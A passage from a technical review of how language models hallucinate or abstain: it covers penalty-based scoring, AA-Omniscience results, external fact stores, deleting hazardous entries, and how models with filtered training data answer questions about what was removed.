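| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | +0.75 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.60 |

The first row applies to a model that has narrowed the proving time to three equally likely values. The model should guess when mistakes are not penalized and abstain under either penalty.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target, t, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. (They print a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Some human exams already penalize wrong answers. The researchers want to add stated targets to the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialized hallucination tests. Whatever the stated target, a model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds it. If the target is hidden, a cautious model does well on some tests and a bold one on others.

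This policy depends on calibration. If a model were 90% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it would answer them all and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucination at first but later increased it. A model that remembers less may be more at risk, because a standard set of questions and answers would contain more facts it had never learned, and training would reward it for stating them anyway.

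### Counting errors and abstentions separately

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the main benchmarks that separate these outcomes. It has 6,000 difficult questions with short answers on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

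The benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

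A calibrated model that answered only when it was more than 50% confident would have an expected net score of at least zero, however few facts it knew. A lack of knowledge alone therefore can't explain a score well below zero, which is a sign that the model claims to know more than it does. Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth.

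By late 2026 the leaders scored much higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removes questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000 according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The table compares some models from each version. Most of the figures for wrong answers and abstentions, and a few of the others, are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores using the definitions above.

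| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First version, 2025* | | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| *Version 1.1, late 2026* | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
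| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

A model can recall fewer facts than another and still make fewer false claims. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but also fewer than half as many wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon recalled less than Claude Fable 5.1 and gave wrong answers about one-fifth as often.

The hallucination rate can be misleading when models differ greatly in knowledge. If two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions, the rate is 12.5% for a model that gets 20 right and 50% for one that gets 80 right. The questions that a strong model fails are also likely to be the hardest. Even so, Fable answered 22% of the questions wrong, which is high for a model that could have abstained.

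A low rate can also mean that a model rarely answers. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Argon was not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy was probably below 50%.

Developers can reduce a model's false claims without reducing its knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

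Another test, SimpleQA Verified, is a revised version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of six Arabic-centred models, uses it to measure how often a model abstains when it fails to give the right answer. All six mostly abstained, in both English and Arabic, whereas most of the open models and two of the three leading commercial models in the comparison nearly always guessed. The six models differ in size, which suggests that training can produce this behaviour in small models as well as large ones. The developers tested them only at a high-effort reasoning setting, so they may abstain less when they answer quickly.

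### Strong reasoning with weak recall

A successful abstraction-favoring objective would produce a model that reasons well but recalls few details. Some ordinary models have a similar profile and give a rough idea of what to expect. Jackson and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2 did well on a broad index of reasoning, coding and other abilities but had high hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku had about the same accuracy as gpt-oss-120b but hallucinated much less. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model weaker on most general tests, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast.

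Strong reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make a model abstain, and a model with weak recall doesn't have to fabricate. The difference between Haiku and gpt-oss-120b probably comes largely from post-training, although the benchmark can't establish the cause. None of these models was trained with an objective designed to discard detail.

A model that recalls little needs a search tool more, and recognizing what it doesn't know helps it decide when to search. Jackson and colleagues warn that a miscalibrated model may skip a search it needs or run one it doesn't. They add that searching well requires some knowledge, such as what an acronym in the question stands for.

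### Moving facts into an external store

Developers can also plan for weak recall by training a model to look facts up. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) does this from the start of pretraining. The training text might include this sentence about rye bread, with a query and its result inserted:

Bake the loaf at [lookup: rye bread, oven temperature → 210 °C] 210 °C.

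The loss covers the ordinary words but not the tokens of the retrieved value. The model practices looking up the temperature and using the result, but the loss doesn't directly reward it for memorizing the temperature. The goldfish loss also leaves out tokens, but it selects them by a hash rather than by whether they are factual values.

To look up a fact while writing, the finished model produces a special token and then names a thing and one of its properties. Software searches a database for the closest match and adds the value to the text, and the model continues from there. The paper reports lower perplexity on new text throughout training. Some of that improvement may come from the supplied values, which make the following words easier to predict, so it isn't clear evidence of better general ability.

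*KARLA* (2026) trains a model to answer from an existing database, using examples generated from that database. It keeps facts outside the model partly because of an estimate that weights can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would be about 250 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters.

Ordinary retrieval, which puts relevant passages into the prompt, needs no special pretraining. The model's weights still contain whatever it memorized, so it can answer from memory if the search fails. This is useful when its memory is right, but it makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from the passages or from memory.

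A limited-memory model depends much more on its store. *Co-LMLM* (2026), a later version of the design, tested this by preventing the model from starting any lookups, and factual precision dropped substantially. Precision normally means the share of a model's claims that are true, so making fewer claims would not lower it. The drop suggests that the model kept making claims without its store, and a larger share of them were false.

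A wrong entry in the store may be worse than having no store. During pretraining, the retrieved value always matches the text that follows, so the model gets little training in rejecting wrong values. If someone wrongly enters 120 °C as the baking temperature for rye bread, the model will probably repeat it. If a loaf has no entry, a search for the closest match can also return the temperature for a different loaf, unless the software rejects poor matches.

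The store offers a sign of ignorance that ordinary weights lack. When a search finds nothing close enough, the software could return "no entry", and developers could train the model to respond to that result by saying it doesn't know. The model wouldn't have to judge its own confidence, but it would still have to recognize that the question called for a lookup.

### Withholding hazardous entries

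An external store should make individual facts easier to withhold, because a developer can delete an entry without retraining the model. *Co-LMLM* tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark for making a model forget chosen information while keeping its other abilities. Afterwards, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's behaviour on the forgotten examples from that of a model that had never learned them. Deletion preserved the model's general performance, whereas NPO, an unlearning method that changes the weights, reduced it. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and TOFU doesn't cover hazardous knowledge.

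A model can also infer a fact after its entry is deleted. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) tested the removal of single Wikipedia articles against a standard of models retrained without the article. A retrained model still predicted some facts from the missing article correctly, and the paper suggests that it inferred them from shared knowledge or from the most similar remaining article.

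Procedures fit this kind of store less well than simple facts. "Rye bread, oven temperature, 210 °C" fits easily in one entry, but the order of steps, or what to do when dough fails to rise, is harder to reduce to a single value. The model still trains with the ordinary loss on any detail that the software doesn't turn into an entry, so it can memorize that detail. Developers would need to check how much of a hazardous procedure had moved to the store before relying on deletion.

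This approach has an advantage for downloadable models over a safeguard that hides knowledge still in the weights. The developer can publish the model without the hazardous entries, so anyone who wants to restore them has to get the details elsewhere.

### What filtered models do when asked

Filtered models are the closest available test of whether a model admits ignorance of a subject that its training left out. The free-response answers that Rathi and Radford collected suggest that, without further training, these models often don't admit it. Some answers to health questions were circular, explaining that a red eye is caused by a red eye. Others were fluent but false, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease. The grading did not count abstentions, so there is no abstention rate to compare with those on AA-Omniscience.

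The filtered models kept some information about what had been removed from their training data. A simple classifier that read their internal states could separate medical tokens from others almost as well as one that read an unfiltered model's, and the difference in accuracy shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford think that the filtered models distinguish tokens they have trained on from tokens they haven't. This could explain why the model trained with token removal learned to refuse health questions so readily.

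Refusal training may not be a good measure of honesty, because the researchers rewarded refusal specifically on health questions. A model could learn to refuse anything medical without learning to recognize its own ignorance in general. The loss-masked model, which still saw the medical tokens, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model, so the filtered model's advantage may also depend on never having seen those tokens. A more direct test would be to train a filtered model to abstain on difficult history and law questions, then see whether it also abstains on medical ones.

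There is even less evidence for unlearned models, because WMDP is a multiple-choice test and its scores don't show what a model would write without the options. No published test appears to have asked filtered or unlearned models open-ended questions about hazardous subjects and counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

A model that had lost only the details might be worse than a filtered model at identifying questions it can't answer. For a model trained without any text on baking, the baking terms in a question about rye bread would be unfamiliar. A model that kept the principles would have learned those terms and could explain how the dough rises and why the crust browns, and only the temperature would be missing. The filtered models were already poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. It is a finer distinction to separate what a model has kept of a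 familiar subject from what it has lost, and teaching it would probably require abstention training that includes questions about the lost details.
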